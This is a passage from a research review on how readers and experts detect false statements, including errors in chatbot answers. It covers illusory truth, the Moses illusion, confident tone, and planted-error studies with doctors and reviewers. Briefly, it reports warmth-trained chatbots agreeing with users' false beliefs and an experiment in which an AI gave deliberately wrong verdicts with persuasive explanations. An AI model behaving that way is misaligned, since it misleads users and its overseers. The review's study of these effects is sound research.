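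The label made true posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and false posts more credible, so readers who saw it were worse at telling them apart. Lin and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that some people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, and also as cold, which makes careful explanations less credible. Participants with a more negative view of AI marked down the labelled true posts more heavily, but their attitude did not make the label a reliable aid for spotting rumours on either topic.

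The result comes from only eight posts. It also differs from earlier research, mostly in Western countries, in which AI labels tended to lower people's opinion of everything labelled. Lin and Zhang think that more favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain the difference. Their experiment can't show how well lay readers spot false science in general, because a pretest removed false posts that readers found too convincing and true posts that they found too doubtful.

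In the study by Tulin and colleagues, some participants watched a two-minute video before judging the headlines, on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. The video's example was a fake report of Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Others watched a similar video about making art, and a control group watched nothing. Many of those who saw the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

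After watching the video, participants were more likely than the control group to call an item fake, whether or not it was. Their average d′, which measures how well they told fake items from real ones, was 0.14, compared with 0.12 in the control group, a difference well within chance. The evidence that the video made people more suspicious is modest. It comes from an analysis that treats some 7,200 ratings as independent, although each person gave eight, and the shift in the criterion, the threshold for calling an item fake, was not statistically significant.

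Experience with generative AI did not help either. Participants who had never come across it called more items fake than those who had, but the two groups were about equally good at telling false items from genuine ones.

The videos gave no advice on how to recognise a false story, and training that does may work better. Tulin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Guess and colleagues of media-literacy training, which teaches specific tips and rules for spotting false news. Belief in both true and false news fell, but it fell further for false news, so people separated the two better. Tulin and colleagues are reluctant to call that a success because trust in accurate reporting also fell. The uneven drop does not by itself prove that d′ rose, since a change in criterion can move belief in true and false items by different amounts. Advice on judging news sources may also be of little use with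 a chatbot's answer, which often names no source.

### One false scientific statement among true ones

No published experiment appears to have tested whether lay readers can find, unaided, a single invented scientific statement in an otherwise true text, or a single altered finding in a summary of a real study.

The TruthfulQA experiments are fairly close in subject. Their questions include whether spicy food causes ulcers, when the brain stops being able to change, and what a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would do to someone below. But participants rated whole answers and did not have to say what was wrong. In addition, at least half of the definite answers were false, a far higher share than a user of a current model would see.

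The Chinese experiment used science posts, but each false post was built around a rumour, so readers had no single false sentence to find. Jain and colleagues had people judge individual sentences from real AI answers, but let them search the web.

*ReFACT* (2025) provides suitable material for such an experiment, with 1,001 question-and-answer pairs across ten scientific fields from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. The researchers used a language model to help corrupt answers written by people, and several annotators checked the results. The dataset includes the location of each error, so a test could require readers to find it. However, the researchers built it to test language models, not members of the public.

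The GPT-3.5 results can be used to make a rough forecast for such a test, assuming that lay readers judge single statements as well as those participants judged whole answers and that one of ten statements is false. Without a warning, readers would flag a subtle error 25% of the time and, on average, 0.8 of the nine true statements, so about one flag in four would be right. If they knew that exactly one statement was false and had to choose it, the formula for picking the odd one out gives a success rate of about 25% for subtle errors and 45% for blatant ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

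These figures probably overstate how well lay readers would flag false statements about specialist science. Most people have heard something about ulcers or Napoleon, but few know anything that would contradict an invented finding about a particular protein.

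## Experiments on the cues readers use and on the effect of rare errors

A reader who knows nothing about a particular protein judges a claim about it by cues such as how familiar the claim sounds, how confident its author seems and how often the same source has been right before. Psychologists study these cues by changing one feature of a statement or its setting and measuring how much people's judgements change.

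A cue is a valid sign of truth only if it is more common in true statements than in false ones. If 90% of a chatbot's true sentences and 90% of its false ones read smoothly, a smooth sentence is no more likely to be true than any other. A reader who relied only on smoothness would then be guessing, probably without knowing it.

### Familiar statements

People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes some of these statements with new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, did this with 567 people, with delays between the lists ranging from none to a month. Repeated statements were rated 4.52 for truth on average and new ones 4.14, and the effect appeared at every delay.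 Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed some statements as many as 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions.

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people read and understand a text. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber argue that people learn this habit because ease and truth often go together. For example, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a sound argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, so ease that comes only from repetition can also make a claim seem true.

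Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. The reader in the earlier examples flags 60% of false statements and 20% of true ones. If repetition lowered this reader's doubt about every statement by 0.37 standard deviations, those rates would fall to about 45% and 11%.

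The effect was much weaker when participants had to judge whether the statements were true the first time they saw them (0.10) than when they only read them (0.47). This is encouraging for paid raters, who judge an answer as they read it, but less so for people who read a chatbot's answer for information. The protection also seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference, and neither did the share of statements that were true. But when people were told which statements were false, on average they rated those statements as less true than new ones.

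### Knowing the right answer

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements, even ones that contradicted their own knowledge, such as a claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The study used statements about both well-known and obscure facts, and ended with multiple-choice questions to check what each participant knew.

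To explain this, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people judge a statement. In the first, people search their memory and find the relevant fact with probability K. If they find nothing, they accept the statement because it feels easy with probability F, and otherwise guess. In the second model, people accept the statement because it feels easy with probability F, and search their memory only if they haven't already accepted it. If g is the chance that a guess is "false", the probability of flagging a false statement is

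memory first: K + (1 − K)(1 − F)g

ease first: (1 − F)[K + (1 − K)g]

Suppose a reader knows the facts behind 60% of the statements and, when they don't know, guesses "false" half the time. For new statements, let F be zero. The reader then flags 80% of false statements and 20% of true ones under either model. If repetition raises F to 0.2, false alarms fall to 16% in both models, while the hit rate falls to 76% in the memory-first model and 64% in the ease-first model. In the memory-first model, d′ stays at about 1.7 because the reader has only become more willing to believe statements. In the ease-first model, d′ drops to about 1.35 because the reader sometimes accepts a statement without consulting what they know.

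The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' results well, but the memory-first model did not. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested both models more stringently in three experiments that also varied the share of true statements. Their results again suggest that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. However, they could not rule out the memory-first model if people know different amounts about the true and false statements. They also caution that F may reflect recognition or familiarity rather than ease. Researchers have tried to make statements easier to read in other ways, such as improving visual contrast, with mixed results.

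The most direct risk for someone checking AI output is an answer that repeats a false claim, for example by stating it in the opening sentence, developing it in the middle and restating it in a closing summary. Rewording the claim each time would probably not help the reader, because Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between word-for-word repetition and repetition of the gist. Popular misconceptions carry a further risk, since readers may have met them many times before the chatbot repeats them. Non-experts are unlikely to have met an invented finding about a protein before, but the same is true of most real findings about proteins, so familiarity can't help them tell the two apart.

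Ease of reading is an even poorer guide to truth, because language models write false sentences as smoothly as true ones. People may be able to learn not to trust it. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that reversed the illusory truth effect by getting participants to associate ease with falsehood. But people need feedback on which statements were false to learn this, and few chatbot users get any.

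### Overlooking a wrong detail

In the Moses illusion, most people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", including many who know that it was Noah's Ark. This makes it a useful comparison for the lay-reader experiments, where readers could miss an error simply because they didn't know the fact.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson. Participants answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, and had the knowledge to notice the distortions. In another experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, put the wrong name at the start and asked whether each statement was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. Both the format and the prominence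 of the name had changed, so either could have caused the improvement.

The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name is related to the right one. People can miss the error when Moses or Abraham replaces Noah, but almost nobody misses it when Nixon does. Readers may compare a sentence with what they remember only until enough of it matches. "Two of each kind", "animals" and "Ark" all fit the story, and so does a biblical patriarch. Another possibility is that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question they think the researcher meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this by asking some participants to ignore small distortions and others to point them out. Participants found it easier to ignore the distortions, although setting one aside after noticing it should have taken an extra step. This suggests that they often didn't notice the distortions.

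Speckmann and Unkelbach made politeness an even less likely explanation by letting participants mark a question as unanswerable. Each participant got 40 questions, half of them distorted. In the second experiment, participants knew the correct name 73% of the time when asked later. Excluding the questions for which a participant didn't know the name only reduced the share of distorted questions they fell for from 54% to 52%.

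The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if mistakes cost them money. One group gained 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each wrong one, another group gained or lost 30 cents, and a control group received only a flat payment.

| Participants | Payment per answer | Distorted questions answered as if sound | Distorted questions flagged | Sound questions wrongly flagged |
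|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 students | None | 49% | 39% | 11% |
| 200 US online workers | None | 53% | 32% | 2% |
| 315 students, in three groups | None | 48% | 40% | 11% |
| | 15 cents | 45% | 43% | 11% |
| | 30 cents | 40% | 45% | 11% |

Participants could earn 30 cents per answer, up to €12, on top of a €4 fee. They fell for the illusion 16% less often than the control group, but still flagged fewer than half of the distorted questions. Using the pooled rates, d′ rises only from about 1.0 to 1.1. In a fourth experiment, which used clearer wording and again offered payments to some participants, people fell for the illusion 39% of the time on average. Paying raters more would therefore probably make them only slightly better at noticing this kind of error.

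The readers in these experiments judged sentences by whether they roughly fit their topic. This check catches a claim about Nixon's Ark, but many errors in AI text substitute something close to the truth, so they fit the topic about as well as true statements do. In Google's Bard advertisement, the model credited one telescope with a discovery made by another. Citation checkers had particular trouble with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

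The experiments also suggest that a false detail is easier to miss when it is in the background of a sentence. A chatbot could write, "Webb, which took the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, orbits about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth." A reader who checks the distance may never think about the claim that Webb took the first picture. Breaking an answer into separate claims and judging each as true or false should make such details more noticeable, although the 26.5% miss rate for Erickson and Mattson's statements shows that even well-informed readers would miss some.

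### Confident and friendly wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models produce answers that varied in assertiveness, then paid raters to look for errors in them. The raters trusted assertive answers more, and the tone distorted their reports of factual errors. This is more worrying than a preference for confident prose, because the raters were asked to find mistakes. A developer who used the reports to compare two models could conclude that the more assertive one was more accurate.

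A human author's confident tone can be informative, because people who know they are unsure often say so. A language model may use the same tone whether it is likely to be right or wrong. Developers can change this to some extent. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, reworded models' explanations to match the confidence implied by the models' internal probabilities. Readers then became better at judging which answers were likely to be correct. The usefulness of tone therefore depends on the system, and a user can't tell from one answer whether the tone is misleading.

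A separate confidence indicator has problems too. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026), 5,151 people saw AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, some with indications of the model's confidence or its sources. These indicators affected first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator showed. In interviews and a survey, people also differed widely on what it means for an AI system to be confident. If one reader takes "80% confident" as reassurance and another takes it as a warning, even a perfectly calibrated number will not have a predictable effect.

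A conversational style has a similar effect to a confident tone. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each person submitted one question and received false information in a style that varied in how conversational it was. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational, even for claims as extreme as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. A small icon warning of possible errors did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer.

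Liao and Sundar's chatbot always gave false information, so the experiment can't show whether people also found true information more credible in a conversational style. If they did, the style would have made people more willing to believe claims in general without affecting how well they told true from false.

There is some evidence that a friendly manner is a sign of lower accuracy. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes*, training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. This suggests that a person choosing between a warm version of a model and a plain one would do better to trust the plain one. It doesn't mean that the friendliest sentence in a given answer is the one most likely to be false.

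Schmidt and Heck cite research by Hilbig, who found that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is framed negatively. For example, people find "20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years" more believable than "80% of marriages last at least ten years", although both describe the same fact. The framing cannot help readers tell which statement is true, because either both are true or both are false.

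### Longer answers and added explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations that accompanied a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answers were right, but the answers were no more accurate, and people were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A longer answer may contain the same false claim as a short one and add nothing relevant to it.

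Asking a chatbot for a short answer may make the answer less accurate. The testing company Giskard compared requests for short answers with neutrally worded requests and found that many popular chatbots made up more information when asked to be brief, according to Government Technology's *Do requests for short answers make AI chatbots hallucinate more?* Giskard compared two ways of asking, so its finding gives no reason to trust the longer of two answers to the same request.

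A longer answer also contains more claims that could be false. If 3% of a model's claims are false and errors occur independently, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is 26% for ten claims and 46% for twenty. So a reader who becomes more confident as an answer gets longer may be right about the main conclusion but wrong to believe every claim in the answer.

Danry and colleagues (2025) showed people news headlines along with an AI system's verdict on whether each was true, sometimes with an explanation. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and the explanations given with them defended the wrong answer. These deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Participants gave less credit to explanations with faulty logic, which is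 some help to a careful reader. But a model can reason validly from a false premise, and a non-expert lacks the factual knowledge needed to spot it.

When the material gets harder, people may rely on these cues more. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed several language models in three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The study is weaker evidence than the experiments above because the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds. Fatigue or the new forms could explain part of the change in the evaluators' judgments.

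### When errors are rare

Readers also use their experience with a source as a cue. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Orchinik, Martel and colleagues tested how quickly people adapt to the share of statements that are true. They randomly assigned participants to a news feed with mostly true or mostly false headlines and asked them to judge each headline. People made more mistakes on whichever type was less common in their feed, and made those mistakes faster. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment and paid participants for accuracy.

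The mistakes were quick, which suggests that participants had formed an expectation and went with it. If they had studied the rare headlines carefully and found them hard to judge, the mistakes should have been slow. Using a computational model of how people deliberate, the researchers concluded that these intuitions work like a Bayesian prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence for it. An earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024), also found that the intuitions carried over to a new environment.

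This carry-over could affect chatbot users. Someone who asks a chatbot mostly everyday questions will see very few errors, and may then trust it as much on a specialised legal or medical question, where it is wrong more often.

The lay readers in the TruthfulQA experiments saw so many false answers that they could learn within minutes to expect errors. Errors are far rarer in ordinary use, so readers would probably catch a smaller share of them.

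Research on visual search gives an idea of how much detection falls when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking luggage at an airport. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that most of it came from people needing more evidence before they reported a tool (a shift in criterion), rather than from a loss of sensitivity.

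If a change in criterion caused the whole increase in misses from 7% to 30%, the criterion moved by about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the lay readers' hit rate for subtle errors from 25% to about 5%, and their false-alarm rate from 9% to about 1%. This is a rough guess, because reading differs from searching an image in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

A person searching an image for a tool can stop before looking at the right part of it. Someone reading an answer from start to finish sees every sentence, which should make the effect smaller. But the person searching for a tool knows what tools look like, whereas a false claim can be about anything and looks no different from a true one. Readers also rarely find out what they missed. If 5% of a chatbot's statements are false, and a reader catches a quarter of those and never learns of the rest,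 the reader will think that only 1.25% are false and may adjust their trust to that figure.

### Is it reasonable to trust by default?

Psychologists disagree about where the tendency to believe comes from. *Illusory implications* describes a proposal by Gilbert that people at first believe every idea they consider and can reject it only in a second step. On this view, a hurried reader accepts false claims because the second step never happens. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory instead holds that people presume others are honest and don't consider the alternative unless something makes them suspicious. Levine regards this as sensible, since most of what people tell one another is honest.

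In the headline experiments, participants who saw mostly false headlines shifted toward disbelief and became more likely to reject the true ones. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to believe. Orchinik and colleagues argue that truth bias is a rational adaptation to settings where most information is accurate. Most of the news Americans read is true, so someone who doubted all of it equally would make more mistakes than someone who believed it.

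Signal detection theory gives the exact version of this argument. A reader who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should set the criterion at

c = (1/d′) × ln{[(1 − b)/b] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)}

where b is the share of statements that are false. The table applies this to a reader with a d′ of 1.1, first assuming that a missed error and a false alarm cost the same.

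| Share of statements that are false | False statements flagged | True statements wrongly flagged | Verdicts that are right | Right if the reader flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 71% | 50% |
| 20% | 24% | 3.5% | 82% | 80% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.5% | 90.3% | 90% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.06% | 95.02% | 95% |

When 5% of statements are false, the ideal reader catches about one false statement in sixty and is right only 0.02 percentage points more often than someone who believes everything. The reader can tell true from false as well as in the first row, but has little reason to use that ability because most of their objections would be mistaken.

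The argument assumes that missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm. If missing an error is 19 times as bad, the best criterion at a base rate of 5% is the same as in the table's first row. A reader using that criterion would flag 71% of false statements and 29% of true ones. In an answer with 20 statements, one of them false, that means looking up about six statements.

In practice, people would have to adjust how suspicious they are of each answer to the harm a mistake in it could do. The Moses experiments don't show whether they can, because participants lost the same amount for a miss as for a false alarm and so had no financial reason to become more suspicious. The headline experiments suggest one obstacle, which is that people's intuitions adapt to how often a source has been right. A chatbot's record on harmless questions doesn't indicate how much harm an error in its next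 answer could do.

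## Studies of experts looking for planted errors

Lay readers fail to flag most subtle errors, but it is hard to judge that result without knowing how specialists do. Researchers have planted errors in neuroscience abstracts, clinical notes, replies to patients and papers sent out for peer review, then asked trained people to check them. The specialists did better than guessing in the studies that allow the comparison. Across all the studies, they missed from a tenth to more than two thirds of the errors, and the task seems to have mattered at least as much as their knowledge.

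### Scores on a common scale

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They rewrote each abstract to give the study a substantially different result while keeping the text coherent. The 171 people who took the test were neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. Each time, they saw the real and altered versions of an abstract and had to pick the real one. They made about six choices each and were right 63.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

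In a two-way choice, the reader compares two levels of doubt. The difference between them varies more than either one does, by a factor of √2, so

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2), which gives d′ = √2 × z(0.634) ≈ 0.5

If a reader with this sensitivity knew that exactly one of 20 statements was false, they would pick the false one about 12% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing.

The score is low partly because BrainBench requires prediction as well as checking. For example, a real abstract might report that a drug slowed learning in mice, while the altered version reports that it sped learning up. If both results fit the rest of the text, a neuroscientist who hasn't read the study can only judge which is more likely, and will tend to be wrong when the real result is surprising. A perfect score was probably impossible, but scores above 63.4% were not, since language models averaged 81.4% on the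 same abstracts. Checking an AI answer is often easier for an expert, because many of its claims concern established facts.

The neuroscientists also rated their own expertise on each abstract. When their ratings were in the top fifth, they were right 66.2% of the time (d′ = 0.6). That figure comes from roughly 200 choices, so the improvement of about three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Their confidence was a better guide to accuracy, because they were right more often when they felt surer.

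In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) gave doctors a task much closer to finding one false claim in an AI answer. Each clinical note in their collection is either correct or contains exactly one error. For most of the flawed notes, the researchers wrote a wrong answer to a medical exam question into the patient's story. For the rest, medical students inserted errors into real notes from University of Washington hospitals.

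In one note, a 23-year-old man who collapsed while pitching in a baseball game has a diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. That condition typically causes a heart murmur, but he had none. Both doctors who took the test changed the diagnosis to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

About half of the test notes contained an error. Doctor 1 correctly judged whether a note had an error 79.6% of the time, and Doctor 2 71.6% of the time. On a stricter measure, the doctors got credit for a flawed note only if they also identified the false sentence, and for a sound note if they judged it error-free. They scored 65.9% and 66.8%, respectively.

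The next table shows the share of flawed notes that each doctor flagged, and the share in which they named the right sentence.

| Type of error | Doctor 1 flagged the note | Doctor 1 named the sentence | Doctor 2 flagged the note | Doctor 2 named the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 83% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Next step in the patient's care | 83% | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Treatment | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% |
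| Choice of drug | 80% | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Organism causing the illness | 73% | 73% | 43% | 29% |

The last row is weak evidence, because the full test set has only 18 such notes. When each row is weighted by how common that error is in the test set, Doctor 1 flagged about 81% of flawed notes and Doctor 2 about 71%. Their overall accuracy implies that they wrongly flagged about 22% and 28% of sound notes, respectively. These rates give a d′ of 1.7 for Doctor 1 and 1.1 for Doctor 2.

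Doctor 1 had the largest gap between detecting that a note contained an error and identifying the false sentence. On the real hospital notes, this doctor correctly judged whether there was an error 76% of the time but was right about the sentence only 42% of the time. In about a third of the notes, Doctor 1 correctly called the note flawed but chose the wrong sentence. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the text, so the doctor may have noticed a contradiction and misjudged which statement was false. Correcting the chosen sentence would have changed a true statement and left the false one in place.

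Some of the planted errors were also debatable, so two doctors could disagree with the exam, and with each other, without either having missed a plain falsehood. In one note about a woman with heartburn and anaemia, the exam's answer was to refer her for an endoscopy, and the flawed version gave a stool test instead. Doctor 2 passed the note as correct, while Doctor 1 objected instead to the lack of follow-up after a cervical biopsy.

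In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score for each aspect, with its reasons, and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

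The participants disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones, for a d′ of 1.1. They caught 29% of the two-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes, and they noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%). The altered scores were judgements of quality, on which these experts often disagreed among themselves, rather than factual claims. But the experts had already scored every video without the AI's help, so unlike most overseers, they had formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

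| Checkers | What they judged | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, subtle errors | Short answers by GPT-3.5 | 25% | 9% | 0.7 |
| Lay readers, blatant errors | Short answers by GPT-3.5 | 48% | 9% | 1.3 |
| Neuroscientists (Luo and colleagues) | Pairs of abstracts | 63% of pairs right | Not applicable | 0.5 |
| Doctor 1 (Ben Abacha and colleagues) | Clinical notes | About 81% | About 22% | 1.7 |
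| Doctor 2 (Ben Abacha and colleagues) | Clinical notes | About 71% | About 28% | 1.1 |
| Teaching experts (Dong and colleagues) | Scores given by an AI | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |

The table is not a ranking, because the groups judged different material. The lay readers judged claims about everyday topics, such as Napoleon's height, and nobody has shown that they could match these specialists on a clinical note or a neuroscience abstract. Text length also matters, because a clinical note can run to ten sentences or more, and the doctors had to judge every sentence correct to pass an error-free note.

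If a note has ten sentences and a doctor may name only one as false, wrongly flagging 22–28% of error-free notes amounts to wrongly flagging roughly 2–3% of true sentences. To name the false sentence in about two thirds of flawed notes at that false-alarm rate, the doctor needs a d′ of about 2.4 per sentence. That is more than twice the sensitivity of the reader in the worked examples, but less than the 2.9 needed to catch 90% of false statements with 5% false alarms.

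### Errors that professionals let through

The doctors who checked the clinical notes were asked only to look for errors, while Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians on a task closer to everyday practice. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average a physician missed two thirds of them.

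Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four drafts. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

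Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Only five caught the mistake about the child with diabetes. Of the 15 who missed it, at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least six edited the reply but left the dangerous error in place. A developer who treated edits as a sign of careful checking would have counted these physicians as careful.

The drafts about the blood clot and the child with diabetes also show a limit of checking one claim at a time. The main fault in each was the lack of an urgent warning. General advice about stomach viruses can be accurate sentence by sentence and still be the wrong thing to tell this child's parents.

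Measuring how well the physicians could tell flawed drafts from sound ones requires both their hit rate and how often they needlessly corrected sound drafts. They caught a third of the errors, which corresponds to a d′ (a measure of this ability) of about 0.9 if they needlessly corrected 10% of the sound drafts, but only 0.1 if they needlessly corrected 30%.

Peer reviewers did about as badly with much more time. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor methodological flaws in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major flaws in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). They found only about one in five of the minor flaws, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry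 on*.

Houghton points out that some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified every flaw, so these counts may understate what reviewers could have found. Some may also have been unfamiliar with randomised trials. But stopping early can't explain the whole result, because reviewers who did not reject a paper had less reason to stop and still found fewer flaws. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

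A flaw in method differs from a false statement, because a paper can accurately describe a bad procedure. The closest parallel in AI output is an answer that draws a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. The premises may all be true, and the overseer has to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### Knowing the subject

Expertise seems to help most when the error lies in the checker's own field, when something at hand contradicts it, and when the checker has enough time and expects to find errors. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than others.

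*Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) shows the effect of the checker's field most clearly, because it tested specialists and non-specialists on the same material. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both subjects, so each group served as the non-experts in the other's subject. Some questions contained a false assumption, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (The forty-niners went to California for gold.) The students knew to look out for errors.

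The students fell for fewer false assumptions in their own subject and were less likely to repeat the errors later. But they still overlooked some, even when Cantor and Marsh bolded and underlined the words that were wrong. They can hardly have skipped over words printed that way, so they more likely judged whether the question sounded right instead of recalling what they knew, even when they had met the facts many times.

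The study of teaching videos included an error that nobody had planted. The narrator of a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA replication takes place in prophase I, but it takes place before the division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video. One of them remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The 12 were experts in teaching, but at least some of them were non-experts in meiosis.

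Experience within a field helps too. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues inserted errors into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and a group of less senior specialists and trainees caught 80.0%, so the senior radiologists missed about half as many.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much larger effect among radiologists in training. The trainees read descriptions of breast-imaging cases along with an AI system's risk estimates. The odds of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give contrary evidence too little weight, were about eleven times lower at the higher level of training. With only about 20 trainees, the true difference could be far smaller.

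Self-rated expertise is a poor guide for an organisation that wants to send each claim to someone who knows the subject. Medical Xpress (2015) describes an experiment in which some participants took an easy quiz on US geography, which left them believing they knew the subject well. They were then more likely than others to say they knew about places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. A rater who feels expert may likewise find an invented place, paper or protein familiar. This is also a reason for caution about the small advantage of the neuroscientists who rated their own expertise highest.

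### Something to check the claim against

The strongest evidence that professionals can catch a single false statement comes from an emergency department in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park et al., 2025), six physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases. An audit found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in.

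This result is encouraging because the error was rare and arose by accident, as errors do in ordinary use. But it comes from only one error and six people. With a result of five out of six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

The physicians also had an unusual advantage, because they had written their own notes on the same 50 cases in a session that ended only an hour before this one. They could reject the splint without any obscure knowledge by comparing the draft with the patient's record and their own notes. A person checking an AI answer about an unfamiliar subject has no such record or notes to compare it with.

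Other physicians, who did not know which version they were reading, rated the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and the edited versions 4.38. This small difference suggests that editing introduced some problems while removing others. The audit also found six omissions in the drafts. These were probably not very serious, because the physicians had left out the same item 58% of the time in the notes they wrote on those cases without the AI's help.

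The radiologists who caught 80–89% of errors had similar help, because the planted errors included misspellings and confusions between left and right. A reader can spot a misspelling from the word alone, and can spot a left-right confusion when a report places a fracture on the left in one sentence and on the right in the next. A radiologist needs little knowledge beyond the report to find such errors, although seniority still made a difference.

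In the clinical notes from the University of Washington, each error likewise had to contradict at least two other parts of the text. BrainBench's altered abstracts were coherent, which gave its experts the least help, and those experts had the lowest sensitivity in the table above. Comparing the studies can't prove that contradictions caused the difference in sensitivity, because the participants and subject matter differed too. But the pattern fits what signal detection theory predicts, since contradictions give readers an extra reason to doubt the false statements but not the true ones.

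This matters for AI answers because a model can easily make a false claim that is consistent with the rest of its answer. The false claim in Google's Bard advertisement, for example, contradicted nothing else in the answer.

### Time and training

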